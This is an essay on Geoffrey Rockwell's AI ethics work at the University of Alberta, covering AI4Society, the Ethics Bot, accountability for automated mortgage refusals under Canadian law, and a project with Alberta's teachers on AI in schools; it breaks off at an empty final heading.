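# Geoffrey Rockwell on the Ethics of AI and His Work at the University of Alberta

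## Rockwell, Alberta's AI research and the founding of AI4Society

Geoffrey Rockwell, a professor at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, works in philosophy and digital humanities, and writes and teaches on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Digital humanities combines the use of computing to study texts and culture with the critical study of computing itself. Rockwell earned his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Toronto and has been at Alberta since 2008, according to his staff profile, the University of Alberta's *Geoffrey Rockwell*. He has long been interested in philosophical dialogue. He published *Defining Dialogue: From Socrates to the Internet* in 2003, and CIFAR's *Geoffrey Rockwell* describes a book in progress on dialogue and AI. He and Stéfan Sinclair developed Voyant Tools, a suite of programs for analysing and visualising texts, which won them the Antonio Zampolli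 Prize, an international digital humanities award, in 2022.

Rockwell directed the University of Alberta's Kule Institute for Advanced Study (KIAS) and was associate director of AI4Society, the university's cross-faculty area for research and teaching on AI. He now holds a research chair at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and, as Amii's *Geoffrey Rockwell* notes, belongs to the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in 2024. In or alongside these posts, he and his colleagues worked on four things: the founding of AI4Society, an argument about accountability and data, a project on AI in schools with the province's teachers, and the use of a chatbot to teach ethics. This section describes what they did in each case and assesses how well the reasoning behind it has held up by late 2026.

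### Machine learning at Alberta

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer has written. A large language model is a machine-learning system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models.

Alberta is strong in AI research mostly because it started early and kept its people. Its computing scientists have worked on AI for more than four decades. Amii dates from 2002 and became a stand-alone institution in 2017, when Canada adopted a national AI strategy centred on three institutes: Amii, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Education News Canada's *New research chairs will help shape the evolving landscape of AI* (2023) records $15 million in public money from Amii to the university in the strategy's first phase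 and another $30 million over five years from 2023.

The best-known member of the group is Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. By June that year the university had 24 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts funded by the national strategy and run by the research organisation CIFAR, according to the University of Alberta's *How the U of A became Canada’s top AI university* (2025). The same article reports a U.S. News ranking that put Alberta first in Canada for AI and 53rd in the world. A year later the university was advertising a different ranking that put it fifth in the world. The two world rankings differ so much that neither deserves much trust, and the people and funding are better evidence of the university's strength in AI.

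As a philosopher interested in AI at Alberta, Rockwell works next to one of Canada's largest groups of people who build it, and they have far more money than philosophers do.

### From a bank's initiative to a signature area

In 2018 Rockwell took his first formal post on AI and society, as co-chair of the AI, People and Society initiative. The AI lab of the Alberta bank ATB sponsored the initiative in partnership with the university. The University of Alberta's announcement quoted the initiative's own description, which promised an "open, community driven platform" where people from the humanities, design, social sciences and technology would help shape a vision of a future that benefits everyone. The description outlined a forum for discussion and gave the co-chairs no say over the bank's own systems.

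AI4Society was a larger project, and it belonged to the university. Alberta designates certain fields as "signature areas" for research and teaching across faculties. A development panel identified the candidates, and the Deans' Council endorsed them. The University of Alberta's *The first three signature areas* lists the earliest as precision health, energy systems and research at the intersections of gender. AI4Society won approval in December 2019 and became one of five signature areas. Its directors planned to launch it in person at the Chancellor's Forum on 1 April 2020, but the formal launch had to move online, to 25 September 2020.

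Eleni Stroulia, a professor of computing science, directed AI4Society, and Rockwell was associate director while also running the Kule Institute. In *Introducing the AI4Society Signature Area* (2020), a joint interview with the University of Alberta before the launch, they described AI4Society in rather different terms.

Stroulia wanted "a hub for policy around artificial intelligence". The explanation that followed was about collecting, managing and analysing data so that evidence could guide decisions, which is at least as much about making policy with AI as making policy about it. Stroulia then listed groups already working on campus: psychiatrists and computing scientists looking for psychiatric indicators in medical data, a group on learning analytics, another on financial technology, and lawyers developing teaching material on digital law. AI4Society would find such groups and help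 them grow and win more grants. It would also talk to companies and the City of Edmonton.

Rockwell's account was more modest. He said AI4Society was "not another project" but "an incubator for teaching and research projects", and he saw his role as building a network for people who lacked the connections he and Stroulia already had. As an example, he cited a pilot study that the Kule Institute had agreed to run with the Alberta Teachers' Association. He wanted philosophers, computer scientists and sociologists to talk to each other. Outside demand was so strong that he worried about having too many partnerships and too little time for original research and students.

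In the abstract of a May 2022 talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2022*, Stroulia listed the fields in which AI4Society had seeded collaborations: manufacturing and construction, health, energy and clean technologies, business and finance, and education. These are mostly areas in which to apply AI. She also wrote that an "awareness of the ethical concerns around data collection" should accompany the design of new algorithms, which presents ethics more as a quality of good technical work than as its own line of research. Rockwell's side of AI4Society is easier to see in its public activities.

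### Podcasts, a conference and the Ethics Bot

The podcast *AI4Society Dialogues* began in January 2021 with a trailer for its first three episodes. *Explore every episode of the podcast AI4Society Dialogues* lists 21 items. Jonathan Schaeffer opened the series by discussing the early days of computing at Alberta. Katrina Ingram, who runs the company Ethically Aligned AI, hosted the second season, which AI4Society produced with the precision health area. One guest, the urological surgeon Adam Kinnaird, explained how his group was combining imaging and genetic sequencing into a risk score for each patient. The podcast was useful because it let researchers explain their own work to the public, though it was not especially critical.

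AI4Society also took part in public events. It was a partner in a Chancellor's Forum on AI, whose panel included a sociologist, a law student, a medical researcher and Stroulia. Its most international event was AI for Information Accessibility, a conference held on 28 September 2022 for the International Day for Universal Access to Information. AI4Society and the Kule Institute hosted it with a research foundation in India and the Broadcasting Commission of Jamaica. Ayushi Khemka, a doctoral student at Alberta, then presented a podcast series made with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American non-profit. The last episode, that December, featured Stroulia and the computing scientist Martha White on gender equity in AI. The events continued after the series ended, and Carnegie Council's *Geoffrey Rockwell* lists him in one on grassroots action and policy in September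 2024.

Carnegie Council's episode *AI for Information Accessibility* (2022) is about the Ethics Bot, a research project run by two doctoral students in philosophy, Emad Mousavi and Paolo Verdini. Mousavi named Rockwell as their supervisor and as one of the experts who judged the bot's answers.

The students started with OpenAI's GPT-2 language model and switched to GPT-3, a better model, when it appeared halfway through the project. They trained the model on textbooks and other documents about the ethics of AI, then asked it the sort of questions one would ask a specialist. A panel that knew a machine had written the answers assessed them as if they were an undergraduate's work. The students wanted to know whether machine-generated text could provoke ethical reflection in the reader. They hoped to use the bot in a classroom next.

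It was a sensible question to ask before ChatGPT came out, but the study's design could do little to answer it. The panel consisted of Mousavi, Verdini, their supervisor and other philosophers and instructors, mostly from the same university. They reflect on ethics for a living, and three of them had a stake in the bot. Only a trial with students could have shown whether its answers would make students think. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so its answers are poor evidence of what a current model would do. The project is still of interest because it tried out, in 2022, an idea that Rockwell later took into his own teaching.

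### The 2024 chair

On 13 February 2024, CIFAR named Rockwell one of five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. They joined more than 120 existing chairs, according to Sandusky's *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2024). It was unusual for a philosopher to hold a chair in AI, and Rockwell saw his appointment as a sign of change. The first chairs had gone to computer scientists, he said in the University of Alberta's *Leading researcher aims to create a meeting of minds* (2024), but now there was an idea of "expanding to everything from ethics to biology to Indigeneity".

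Alberta's own hiring allows only a partial test of Rockwell's claim, because he was talking about a national programme and this is one university. In February 2023, the university planned 20 new chairs, with five in computing science and 15 in health, energy and Indigenous leadership. One of the two Indigenous chairs would support Indigenous-led work in epidemiology and health data. The other would study how AI will affect the future of Indigenous peoples, possibly with colleagues from the digital humanities. The plan therefore included both biology and Indigeneity a year before Rockwell spoke, but ethics was not among its focus areas.

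The AI research that the university promoted in 2025 fits the same pattern. Its examples that June were a note-taking tool for emergency doctors, an estimate of the boreal forest available to mitigate climate change, and apps for people with disabilities. A month earlier, it had opened an AI + Health Hub with more than 120 researchers from 10 faculties, according to Rutherford's *Harnessing AI to improve access to quality health care* (2025). The hub brings faculties together on the scale that AI4Society once hoped for, but in a single applied field.

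The hiring campaign closed in May 2026 with 25 researchers, five more than planned, some of whom also became Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. In *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign*, Vernon (2026) described them as working at the intersection of AI and health, energy, space exploration and agriculture, under the label "AI+X". The announcement mentions no post in ethics or the humanities, though one of the 25 may still work on such questions, since it lists fields rather than individual researchers. Rockwell's remark looks about half right. The chairs did spread beyond computer science, but at Alberta mainly into other sciences that can use AI. His own appointment is the clearest evidence for the "ethics" part of his remark.

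### After 2023

Stroulia led AI4Society from 2020 to 2023 and had by then also become vice dean of science, according to the Alberta Biodiversity Monitoring Institute's profile *Dr. Eleni Stroulia*. It is unclear who succeeded her, if anyone did. The University of Alberta's *Directory* lists a unit for signature research areas under the vice-president for research but has no separate entry for AI4Society. This is weak evidence that AI4Society has closed, since the general unit may cover it. Still, the university's intended "central point" for AI should be easier to find, and the visible activity in 2025 and 2026 is elsewhere, in the health hub, the Amii hires and a new President's Task Force on the "AI-enabled university".

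The Kule Institute continues under Michael O'Driscoll, a literary scholar who works on poetry and sound, according to the University of Alberta's *Michael O'Driscoll*. His work also touches on computing. In 2025 MIT Press published his edition of Jackson Mac Low's *The Complete Stein Poems*, an early experiment in writing with a computer. But AI was more Rockwell's subject than the institute's. The institute's endowment is for the study of major political, social and cultural issues, with the history and culture of Ukraine as a founding concern.

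### What oversight amounts to

None of the bodies that Rockwell helped to lead appears to have had the power to oversee technical research by reviewing plans before the work started, demanding changes, or stopping a project.

AI4Society depended on people who wanted to join. Rockwell invited colleagues to bring an initiative and a list of the kinds of people they hoped to meet. Stroulia spoke of being a "concierge", someone who can decline to introduce people but can't stop them from going ahead without an introduction.

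The Kule Institute has more formal authority, but over fewer fields. According to the Kule Institute for Advanced Study's *Governance Bodies*, a research committee judges grant applications, while an administrative board sets the research themes and approves the annual budget. They can turn a project down, which may end it. But the money they control goes to the humanities, social sciences and fine arts, so a computing scientist with a grant from Amii would never need their approval.

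The university now has a newer body, the Steering Committee on AI, which is to provide "strategic oversight, direction, and guidance" as AI enters teaching, research and operations. It reports to the provost and to the president's executive committee, and Rockwell sits on its research sub-committee. According to the University of Alberta's *Using Artificial Intelligence at the U of A*, the sub-committee's task is to understand the ethical uses of AI in research and to promote proper use. Its remit does not include the power to approve or halt projects, and it covers researchers who use AI, such as a biologist using a chatbot, and only incidentally those who build it. The firmest constraint in the university's AI policies is that only Gemini, Google's model, has institutional approval for handling university data.

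The research ethics boards, a separate unit under the vice-president for research, hold the power to refuse a study. Such boards exist to protect human participants. Training a program on a simulated game involves no participants in the ordinary sense, so much machine-learning research probably never comes before the boards.

Rockwell's organizations could only convene, fund and teach, and his own students gave a reason to think this limit matters. Mousavi held that ethics should come before a project begins but in practice comes after something has gone wrong. Verdini further argued that the delay is built into modern research, which follows the rule "If you can, then you must." Many systems are also black boxes, whose outputs outsiders can see but whose reasons they can hardly inspect, so people often judge a system only once it is in use. If Verdini is right, a network of willing colleagues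 will tend to hear about risky projects late.

Rockwell could fairly reply that AI4Society had to attract computing scientists who did not need it, and that a panel of philosophers with a veto would have attracted very few. He could add that early discussion can change a design more easily than a refusal at the end. That is plausible, but supporting it would take an example of a project that its makers changed after such a discussion. Stroulia's 2022 summary of AI4Society's work instead counts the collaborations started.

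## The refused mortgage: accountability, data and the limits of principles

In January 2019 Rockwell used a refused mortgage as an example of AI accountability. He said that a person turned down by a bank should be able to "petition" the data and the algorithm behind the decision, as well as the assumptions underlying the calculation. Earlier that month he had attended a Montreal forum on AI ethics with other academics, industry leaders and federal officials. According to the University of Alberta's *Making AI accountable easier said than done, says U of A expert*, he reported a consensus among experts that algorithms for matters such as credit and medical diagnosis should be transparent and accountable, but said that this is hard to achieve.

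It is not certain which forum this was. The university described a national forum held in the same month as its article. The obvious candidate is the G7's conference on AI, for which CIFAR (2018) published a discussion paper on accountability, but that conference was international and met in a different month, on 6 December 2018 in Montreal.

### What the applicant would need to see

Data, algorithm and assumptions give rise to different complaints. Suppose a lender refuses a self-employed carpenter a mortgage. The data are the facts it held about her, such as her income, debts and past payments. If a stranger's missed payment is in her file, she needs to see little more than the file. The algorithm is the procedure that turned those facts into a score and compared it with a cut-off. She would need it to check whether the lender treated her as it treats everyone else. The assumptions are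 harder to find, because they may not be written down. The lender may have assumed that people with irregular incomes are bad risks, or that borrowers from ten years ago are a good guide to borrowers now. She might have good reason to object to these assumptions even if her data and the calculation were correct.

She could get some answers from an old-fashioned scorecard. Say the lender requires 620 points, and she has 605 after losing 25 for a late payment. She can see that without the late payment she would have had 630 and passed. With a machine-learning model, the developer gives a program many past loans and their outcomes, and the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody chooses the numbers one by one, and there may be no number that stands for "late payment". The effect of a late payment on her score can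 depend on her income, her savings and many other facts at once, so even if the lender gave her every number in the model, she still wouldn't have a reason for the refusal.

Rockwell said the problem with such black boxes comes from the way they adapt to "thousands upon thousands of examples". The lender may not understand the refusal either, so the problem is more than secrecy.

He added that a solution "may require regulation", and that even business people who usually resist regulation were talking about it. He might be right. In the mortgage example, the lender chooses the model and profits from any extra accuracy, while the applicant is harmed by a refusal that nobody can explain. A loan file is a fairly short table of facts, and on such data a model simple enough for people to understand can often be nearly as accurate as a complicated one. But a lender has little reason to give up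 even a small gain in accuracy unless regulation requires it.

In an interview that Amii (2023) published in December, Rockwell said he was "particularly worried" about uses of AI that are "out of sight", such as when a government office or a bank uses it to decide someone's credit score. He considered such problems more immediate than superintelligence. People can't contest an automated decision as such if they don't know it was automated, so a right to an explanation is of little use without a right to be told that the decision was automated.

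### Why principles are not enough

Rockwell thinks humanists have a part to play in such problems. His argument, spread over several talks and papers, has three premises.

Rockwell's first point is that ethical principles are weak. In his 2020 interview with the University of Alberta about AI4Society, he noted an "explosion of principles developed for AI" and asked, "what if nobody abides by them?" The legal scholar Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, supports him well. Her main example is the Montréal Declaration of 2018, a set of ten principles for AI that range from well-being to sustainable development. Raso points out that engineers and lawyers also work under broad principles, but they need a licence to practise, and officials can investigate complaints and impose penalties. The Declaration has no comparable system of licensing and enforcement. Her argument is convincing, but it most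 directly suggests enforcement as the remedy, which is a job more for legislators and regulators than for philosophers.

The role for humanists comes from a second premise, about data. Rockwell took up the question of how to get "beyond principles and check lists" in a lecture announced for 26 May 2021 (Unander, 2021, *iInstitute / Digital Humanities webinar*). Linnaeus University's *The Ethics of Datafication and AI* summarises his answer as looking at the data used in training, especially if the aim is to avoid bias. CIFAR had likewise warned in its paper for the G7 that biased data sets can entrench and spread their biases through AI. Bias can also come from the criterion used to rank people. A lender that ranks applicants by expected profit will refuse different people from one that ranks them by ability to repay, even if both use the same records, and better records would not settle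 which ranking is fair.

Rockwell's third premise is that humanists were dealing with datafication long before the current interest in AI. Datafication means turning records of people and culture into data that machines can process. Archivists, editors and librarians have had to decide what to keep, how to describe it and who may see it. Rockwell concluded that this experience gives humanists a role in AI ethics.

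The conclusion follows if those skills carry over from letters and literary texts to loan files. Some of them probably do, since asking who made a record and why makes sense for any archive. But statisticians ask much the same thing when they look for selection bias, and they also have methods for estimating its size. The argument therefore supports giving the work to someone with an archivist's habits, whether or not they come from a humanities department. Rockwell's institute wanted the two groups to work together. It planned a conference in Edmonton called "AI, Ethics and Society", which the University of Alberta presented as part of an effort to "engage the science and technology rather than follow it".

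### The papers with Bettina Berendt

Rockwell had worked out much of this earlier with the computer scientist Bettina Berendt. They wrote two papers after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance by the United States and its allies.

*Is it Research or is it Spying?* (2015), which they wrote with Marco Büchler, was about people who analyse data. Digital humanities and data science students were getting jobs in corporate analytics and intelligence services, and the three argued that teachers were therefore responsible for making them think about the ethics of the work. Scholars and these employers can use the same techniques. For example, a method for identifying the author of an old play may also help an agency identify the author of an anonymous post.

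Two years later, in *Information Wants to Be Free, Or Does It?*, Rockwell and Berendt (2017) treated datafication as a series of decisions about what to capture, what equipment to use, how to describe the data and how to make it available. Data had become very easy to capture. Spies once had to steam open letters, but people now post their own photographs online and their friends label them. Rockwell and Berendt asked whether anyone should trust inferences from "big and dirty data", and whether it is ethical to use such data in decisions that affect people. The refused mortgage is an example of such a decision.

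Rockwell and Berendt devoted much of the essay to attacking the slogan in its title, which comes from the American writer Stewart Brand. They replied that information doesn't want anything. People decide whether to collect and release it, and the slogan lets them avoid responsibility for that decision. They also denied that wider access is always good. In many communities people tell a story at the right moment to the right person, but an open archive makes it available to everyone at any time. The story also belongs to the community, so a single member may have no authority to consent to its release.

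The essay's most revealing example is a project at Alberta. When Gamergate, a bitter online conflict over video-game culture, broke out, Rockwell's team began collecting tweets that used the hashtag and scraping material from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. The team realised that they needed to think about the ethics of keeping this material only after they had started depositing it in an archive. They then published a preliminary ethics statement alongside selected parts of the data. Mousavi's complaint about AI, that people consider ethics after the event, applies here to people who study ethics professionally. The episode counts somewhat against the idea that humanists bring better habits to data, though the team noticed the problem and explained its reasoning in public.

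Rockwell and Berendt offered no procedure for avoiding such mistakes. They thought a code of conduct "might be a good place to start", but they wanted a continuing practice of respect for the people whose words and lives are recorded in archives. They drew on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and the needs of particular people more than from general rules.

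### Care, repair and a flawed archive

By the 2021 lecture this had become an "ethic of care and repair" for digital archives that can have "cascading impact". Care applies to how people build and keep an archive, and repair presumably applies to faults that are found once it is in use and may already have spread to other systems.

Schram and Whitson (2018), in *Why a Humanist Ethics of Datafication Can't Survive a Posthuman World*, a reply to the 2017 essay, listed police records among those that reproduce histories of racism and class prejudice. For example, two districts of equal size might each have 500 people who commit a minor offence in a given year. If police patrol one district lightly and catch 10% of its offenders, but patrol the other heavily and catch 30%, their records will contain 50 offenders from the first and 150 from the second. A model trained on those records will rate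 people in the heavily patrolled district as three times the risk, although the true rates are equal. If the police use those ratings to plan patrols, next year's records will probably be even more skewed. If a lender buys the ratings, the error can affect who gets a mortgage.

Every entry in this archive is accurate, so checking them individually would reveal no errors. The developer needed to know how the police had gathered the entries, which a careful archivist would have recorded. If the catch rates are known, dividing by them corrects the counts, since 50 divided by 0.1 and 150 divided by 0.3 both give 500. Real catch rates are much less certain, and sometimes the most an archivist can honestly do is warn against using the records to compare districts. Someone would also have to find the models already trained on the archive and retrain or withdraw them, which an archivist can request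 but usually can't order.

### Whether curation can scale

Rockwell and Berendt were already worried in 2017 that projects like Google Books would make small, carefully edited collections look irrelevant. Nobody can curate the training data for large language models the way an editor curates a text, because developers now use ten trillion words or more. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 300,000 years to read that much.

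People can still choose the sources, document where they came from, inspect samples and write programs to filter the rest. These are curatorial decisions too, and each may affect billions of words. But AI companies' staff make them, and outside humanists have no say unless the company or the law gives them one. A lender's archive might hold only a few hundred thousand loans, with a few dozen facts about each, and a small team could find out how the lender collected the data. Rockwell's argument about curation is therefore much stronger for the mortgage model than for a chatbot.

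Schram and Whitson also objected that if careful scholars decline to collect data, companies will go on collecting it, and the public will have no independent way to check what the companies infer from it. People under police or welfare surveillance, moreover, cannot opt out. They argued that any scholarly ethic must come with efforts to regulate corporate data practices and make them more transparent. They are right that a bank won't collect less data because scholars do. But Rockwell and Berendt asked scholars to think about each project, not to stop collecting data, and universities could hardly match corporate collections by scraping more. Schram and Whitson also held that data now only rarely point back to human actors. Whether or not that is true in general, a credit file is about a particular person.

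### Whether an explanation would help

If the lender does explain its refusal, it might list the facts that counted most against the carpenter, or tell her the smallest change that would have reversed the result, such as paying off $4,000 of debt. Either explanation could help her spot a mistake or prepare a better application.

With a black box, however, the explanation usually comes from a second calculation that approximates how the model behaves in cases like hers. The explanation can be wrong about what mattered, and two methods may give different reasons for the same refusal. It also covers only her case, so someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to find out whether the lender turns down self-employed people unfairly often.

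CIFAR's paper argued more generally that transparency does not by itself produce accountability. It also cautioned against judging AI more harshly than the arrangements it replaces, and a human loan officer can also give a vague or misleading reason. Raso quotes a sensible standard from the Montréal Declaration, that the justification should take the same form we would demand of a human who made the same kind of decision. A lender can meet that standard without examining the algorithm's inner workings. It would have to state which facts counted and defend its use of them, and someone on its staff would need the power to change the result. Rockwell's word "petition" fits this better than his remarks about looking inside the algorithm, because a petition is addressed to someone who can act on it.

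### What a refused applicant can demand in Canada

In 2026 the carpenter's rights depend on where she lives and who refused her. They are strongest in Quebec, where Law 25 (formerly Bill 64) added section 12.1, on automated decisions, to the province's private-sector privacy act. According to the law firm Lavery, the section took effect on 22 September 2023, two years after the bill received assent. A company that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person so. If she asks, it must also tell her what personal information it used, the main factors behind the decision and her right to have the information corrected. She can then "submit observations", as BLG's *Québec Privacy Law Reform* puts it, to an employee who is in a position to review the decision but has no duty to reverse it.

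Whether section 12.1 applies depends largely on the word "exclusively". Caron, in *Law 25*, defines exclusively automated decisions as those made "without any human involvement", which might let a lender avoid the section by having a clerk approve each result. Torys (2022) writes of decisions "without independent human judgment", and a clerk who approves everything would hardly be exercising such judgment. The section clearly covers a credit union in Quebec, but whether it applies to a bank there is open to dispute, because federal privacy law has generally governed banks.

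If a federal department makes the decision, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies. It requires the department to give notice before a system makes a decision "in whole or in part", so the duty applies even if a clerk signs the decision. The department must then give the person a "meaningful explanation" of how and why it reached the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that departments must provide recourse. On paper, these rules address Rockwell's worry about government offices quite directly. In 2024 Raso found that departments were completing the required impact assessments "slowly but steadily".

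The directive does not bind banks, and Parliament never passed the bill that would have done most to fill that gap. Bill C-27 contained both the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated the companies behind high-impact systems, and a separate privacy act with a right to an explanation of important automated decisions. But an MP questioning witnesses, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, noted that the bill, unlike Quebec's law, gave people no way to oppose the use of such a system or have its decision reviewed. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. That September, the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced an AI Strategy Task Force, according to Baritugo (2025) in *ALL IN Conference 2025*. No replacement for the bill appears to be in force.

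A carpenter in Edmonton whose bank refuses her a mortgage therefore has to rely mainly on the older federal privacy act. She can ask to see the personal information the bank holds about her and challenge any errors. The bank may withhold confidential commercial information, which could well include its scoring method. Rockwell also wanted her to be able to petition about the assumptions. The closest Canadian rule requires federal departments to publish impact assessments for their automated systems, but it doesn't apply to her bank.

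## AI in schools: the project with Alberta's teachers

The pilot study that Rockwell mentioned in 2020 was probably a scoping project that ran from November 2020 to June 2021. The partners were the Kule Institute, the university's Faculty of Education and the Alberta Teachers' Association (ATA), the province's teachers' union and professional body. They wanted to find out how AI was likely to affect schools and which ethical and policy problems needed attention, to guide later research and policy. They were mainly interested in teachers' work.

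*AI & Education Scoping Project* (Adams and Lemermeyer, 2021), the final report, describes a team of three ATA staff, two professors and a research assistant. Cathy Adams, who works in education, was one of the professors, and Gillian Lemermeyer was the assistant. The report's appendix adds a seventh member, a programme coordinator from the Kule Institute. The ATA and the institute funded the work, with help from two other grants. The team held seven formal meetings of about an hour each, the first in November and the rest roughly monthly.

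Rockwell was the other professor. The appendix lists his university posts but no particular task. He wrote notes on Plato for the last meeting, and his initials are next to some of the follow-up tasks, such as finding university money to prepare a larger grant application. He helped fund, discuss and extend the project, while Adams and Lemermeyer sorted the software and wrote the report.

### What schools were already using

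Adams and Lemermeyer sorted AI in schools into four groups by whose work it changed. Teachers could use programs that drafted lesson plans, watched students during exams or scored essays. Learners had speech-to-text software, tutoring programs that adapted to their test results, and text generators. The curriculum group covered what students now needed to learn about AI, such as how people make deepfakes (realistic fake images or video) and how an algorithm can treat some groups unfairly. Administrators had systems that predicted which students would drop out or rated teachers' performance.

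This way of sorting helps show whether a person can refuse an AI tool. A student can ignore a grammar checker's suggestion, but she can't opt out of her school district's forecast about her. Adams and Lemermeyer admitted that their finer categories did not capture the complexity of teachers' work. The team also noticed that some of the ethical problems people raised about AI, such as student data privacy, had troubled schools for years with ordinary educational software.

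### Four principles for schools

The team then looked for ethical guidelines on AI in schools and found five, all from 2019 or later. They came from researchers working for the Australian government, the World Economic Forum, UNESCO, UNICEF and the British Institute for Ethical AI in Education. The World Economic Forum's document reflected a single workshop, UNESCO's reflected a single conference, and UNICEF's was still a draft.

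All five shared much with general AI ethics, including transparency, fairness, privacy and the avoidance of harm. Adams and Lemermeyer found four further principles:

- Pedagogical appropriateness means that an AI tool should suit the needs and development of the learners, with evidence that it helps them learn.
- Children's rights are rights that children hold themselves, which schools and companies must respect when they use AI.
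- AI literacy means teaching students about AI, in and out of class, so that they are prepared for its present and future uses.
- Teacher well-being covers the effect of AI on teachers' workload and on their power to do their job.

Support for these principles was uneven. All five documents clearly included pedagogical appropriateness and AI literacy, but only UNESCO and the British institute directly addressed teacher well-being. Teacher well-being was also the principle in which a teachers' union had the most obvious interest. That doesn't make it wrong, since exhausted teachers are bad for students too, but five documents are limited evidence for calling it an emerging principle.

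The principles can also conflict. An automatic essay grader might save a teacher time but give students little feedback on how to improve. The list does not rank the principles, so someone still has to choose between them. Dron and George (2026) object that AI ethics principles in education generally have fuzzy definitions and raise questions of power. A school board, a software company and a teacher could all accept the word "appropriate", for example, and still disagree about whether a particular product is appropriate.

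### Grades, cameras and a spelling question

From February 2021, the team discussed specific uses of AI at its meetings, pairing each with a scholarly article. The first example came from the International Baccalaureate, which runs a school diploma taken around the world. When the pandemic stopped its 2020 exams, it used AI to help set final grades from students' past work and other historical data, and thousands of students and parents protested.

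The team asked who is at fault when such a grade seems unfair, and how a student can appeal. They also discussed grades that felt "predestined". If the historic data include past results from each student's school, two students with identical coursework could get different grades because of how earlier students performed, and neither could change that by producing better work. The team also felt that the system gave no weight to teachers' judgement. That judgement has its own problems, though. When England dropped a similar formula that summer and used teachers' estimates instead, the share of top grades rose sharply. The case led the team to ask what advice school authorities need before they sign contracts with AI providers.

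In March the team discussed two videos about monitoring students. One was an advertisement, set in Nigeria, for cameras that judge students' engagement from their faces and behaviour. It was unclear whether any school used them. The other showed Chinese classrooms where cameras and brain-wave headbands measured students' concentration, and the results went to teachers and parents. Some children said their parents had punished them for low scores.

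The team doubted that anyone, human or machine, can reliably read emotion from a face. It also asked whether a child could refuse, and whether children would learn to manage their expressions and eventually their feelings. Better sensors might resolve the doubt about accuracy, but they wouldn't help a child who doesn't want her attention measured. The team asked how anyone should assess such a product before it reaches a classroom, including whether it is pedagogically appropriate.

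April's case was much more ordinary. Ahmed, a grade 7 student learning English, asked his teacher how to spell "professional". Before she could help him sound it out, he said the word to his laptop, and the program Read&Write spelled it. The team worried that a child who does this often may come to prefer the software to the teacher for everything, and that students might leave school good at using the program but barely literate.

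One anecdote can't show that this happens. Ahmed was writing a biography, and a quick answer may have let him concentrate on it. If the aim was to learn spelling, the software probably hindered him. A school could find out more by comparing students' unaided spelling after a term with the program and after a term without it. The team instead asked who decides how much students use a technology, and by what criteria. It observed that teachers often have no say.

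### Plato and the essay machine

The last case, in June, was Sudowrite, a writing program built on GPT-3, the language model behind the later version of the Ethics Bot. Guided by Rockwell's notes, the team used a passage in Plato's *Phaedrus* to think about the program. Socrates tells how the god Theuth offers writing to Thamus, the king of Egypt, as a *pharmakon* for memory and wisdom. The Greek word can mean a remedy or a poison. Theuth means a remedy, but Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memory, rely on marks outside themselves, and seem wise without being wise. He adds that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of the good or harm it will do.

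Sudowrite can both help and harm students in the same classroom. A suggested sentence may get a stuck student writing again, but a student who accepts every suggestion may never learn to get unstuck alone. The king's remark about inventors also supports the team's view that teachers, as well as software companies, should help decide how schools use these tools.

The comparison explains why the same tool can both help and harm, but a teacher can't use it to decide how much to allow. Thamus was probably right that literate people memorise less, but writing also made long arguments like Plato's possible. Writing stores a thought that someone has already had, whereas an AI text generator can do the composing, which is often what the student is supposed to practise.

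The team also asked why students should not use AI to write essays if teachers use it to mark them. One answer is that students write to learn, and teachers already know how to write. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because teachers who read the essays also learn what their students have misunderstood.

All of this was discussion among a few people. The team included no students or parents, did not try out any product, and still planned to talk to more teachers. The project had set out to identify possible policy recommendations and ended mostly with questions, which is acceptable for a scoping exercise. One question, how schools should teach AI writing tools, was well timed because the team asked it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

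### "Interviewing" the software

Adams, Lemermeyer and Rockwell, joined by Patti Pente of the Faculty of Education, published the comparison of guidelines as a short conference paper in 2021 and returned to the subject in a 2023 journal article. Their most substantial addition to the scoping report was *Artificial Intelligence and Teachers' New Ethical Obligations* (Adams, Pente and colleagues, 2022), in which five authors, including Rockwell and the ATA's Joni Turville, refined the inventory and tried out three of the programs.

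The authors called the trials "interviews". A user tries a program for the first time and records what it encourages or discourages, and the authors then consider what obligations a teacher would have to students in that situation. The method comes from posthumanism, which here means the view that people and their tools shape each other, so the authors study the teacher and the software together.

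The most useful interview was with GraderAide, which scores essays. A teacher pasted in an old essay from graduate school, labelled it as grade 12 work and got 80%. The program also gave six scores out of 6: 5, 5, 4.4, 4.2, 4.3 and 3. Their unweighted average is 72%, or 70% without the overall "holistic" score. The 80% must have come from a hidden weighting, which the teacher could not find in the user guide. Adams and colleagues concluded that a teacher should not stand by a grade that she can't explain to the student. They suggested using such a program only for feedback on drafts, though they acknowledged that its scores might prove fairly accurate over time.

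This turns the broad principle of transparency into a duty that teachers can act on. Anyone who thinks students deserve reasons for their grades could reach the same conclusion without relying on posthumanist theory.

In the Sudowrite interview, the user tried the program on a dissertation about nurses' touch. It invented references, but it also produced a sentence that said exactly what the writer had been trying to say. The authors wondered what students might lose if they no longer had writer's block. They also warned that plagiarism checkers would miss the program's text because it was original. The third program, Text2Art, made pictures from the words of a graphic novel and raised questions about copyright, privacy and bias.

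These were single encounters, all by adults, one of whom was writing a dissertation, so they can't show how a fifteen-year-old would use the tools. The programs are also old now, but the invented references and the unexplained grade are still good examples of what a teacher should check.

### Alberta's teachers after ChatGPT

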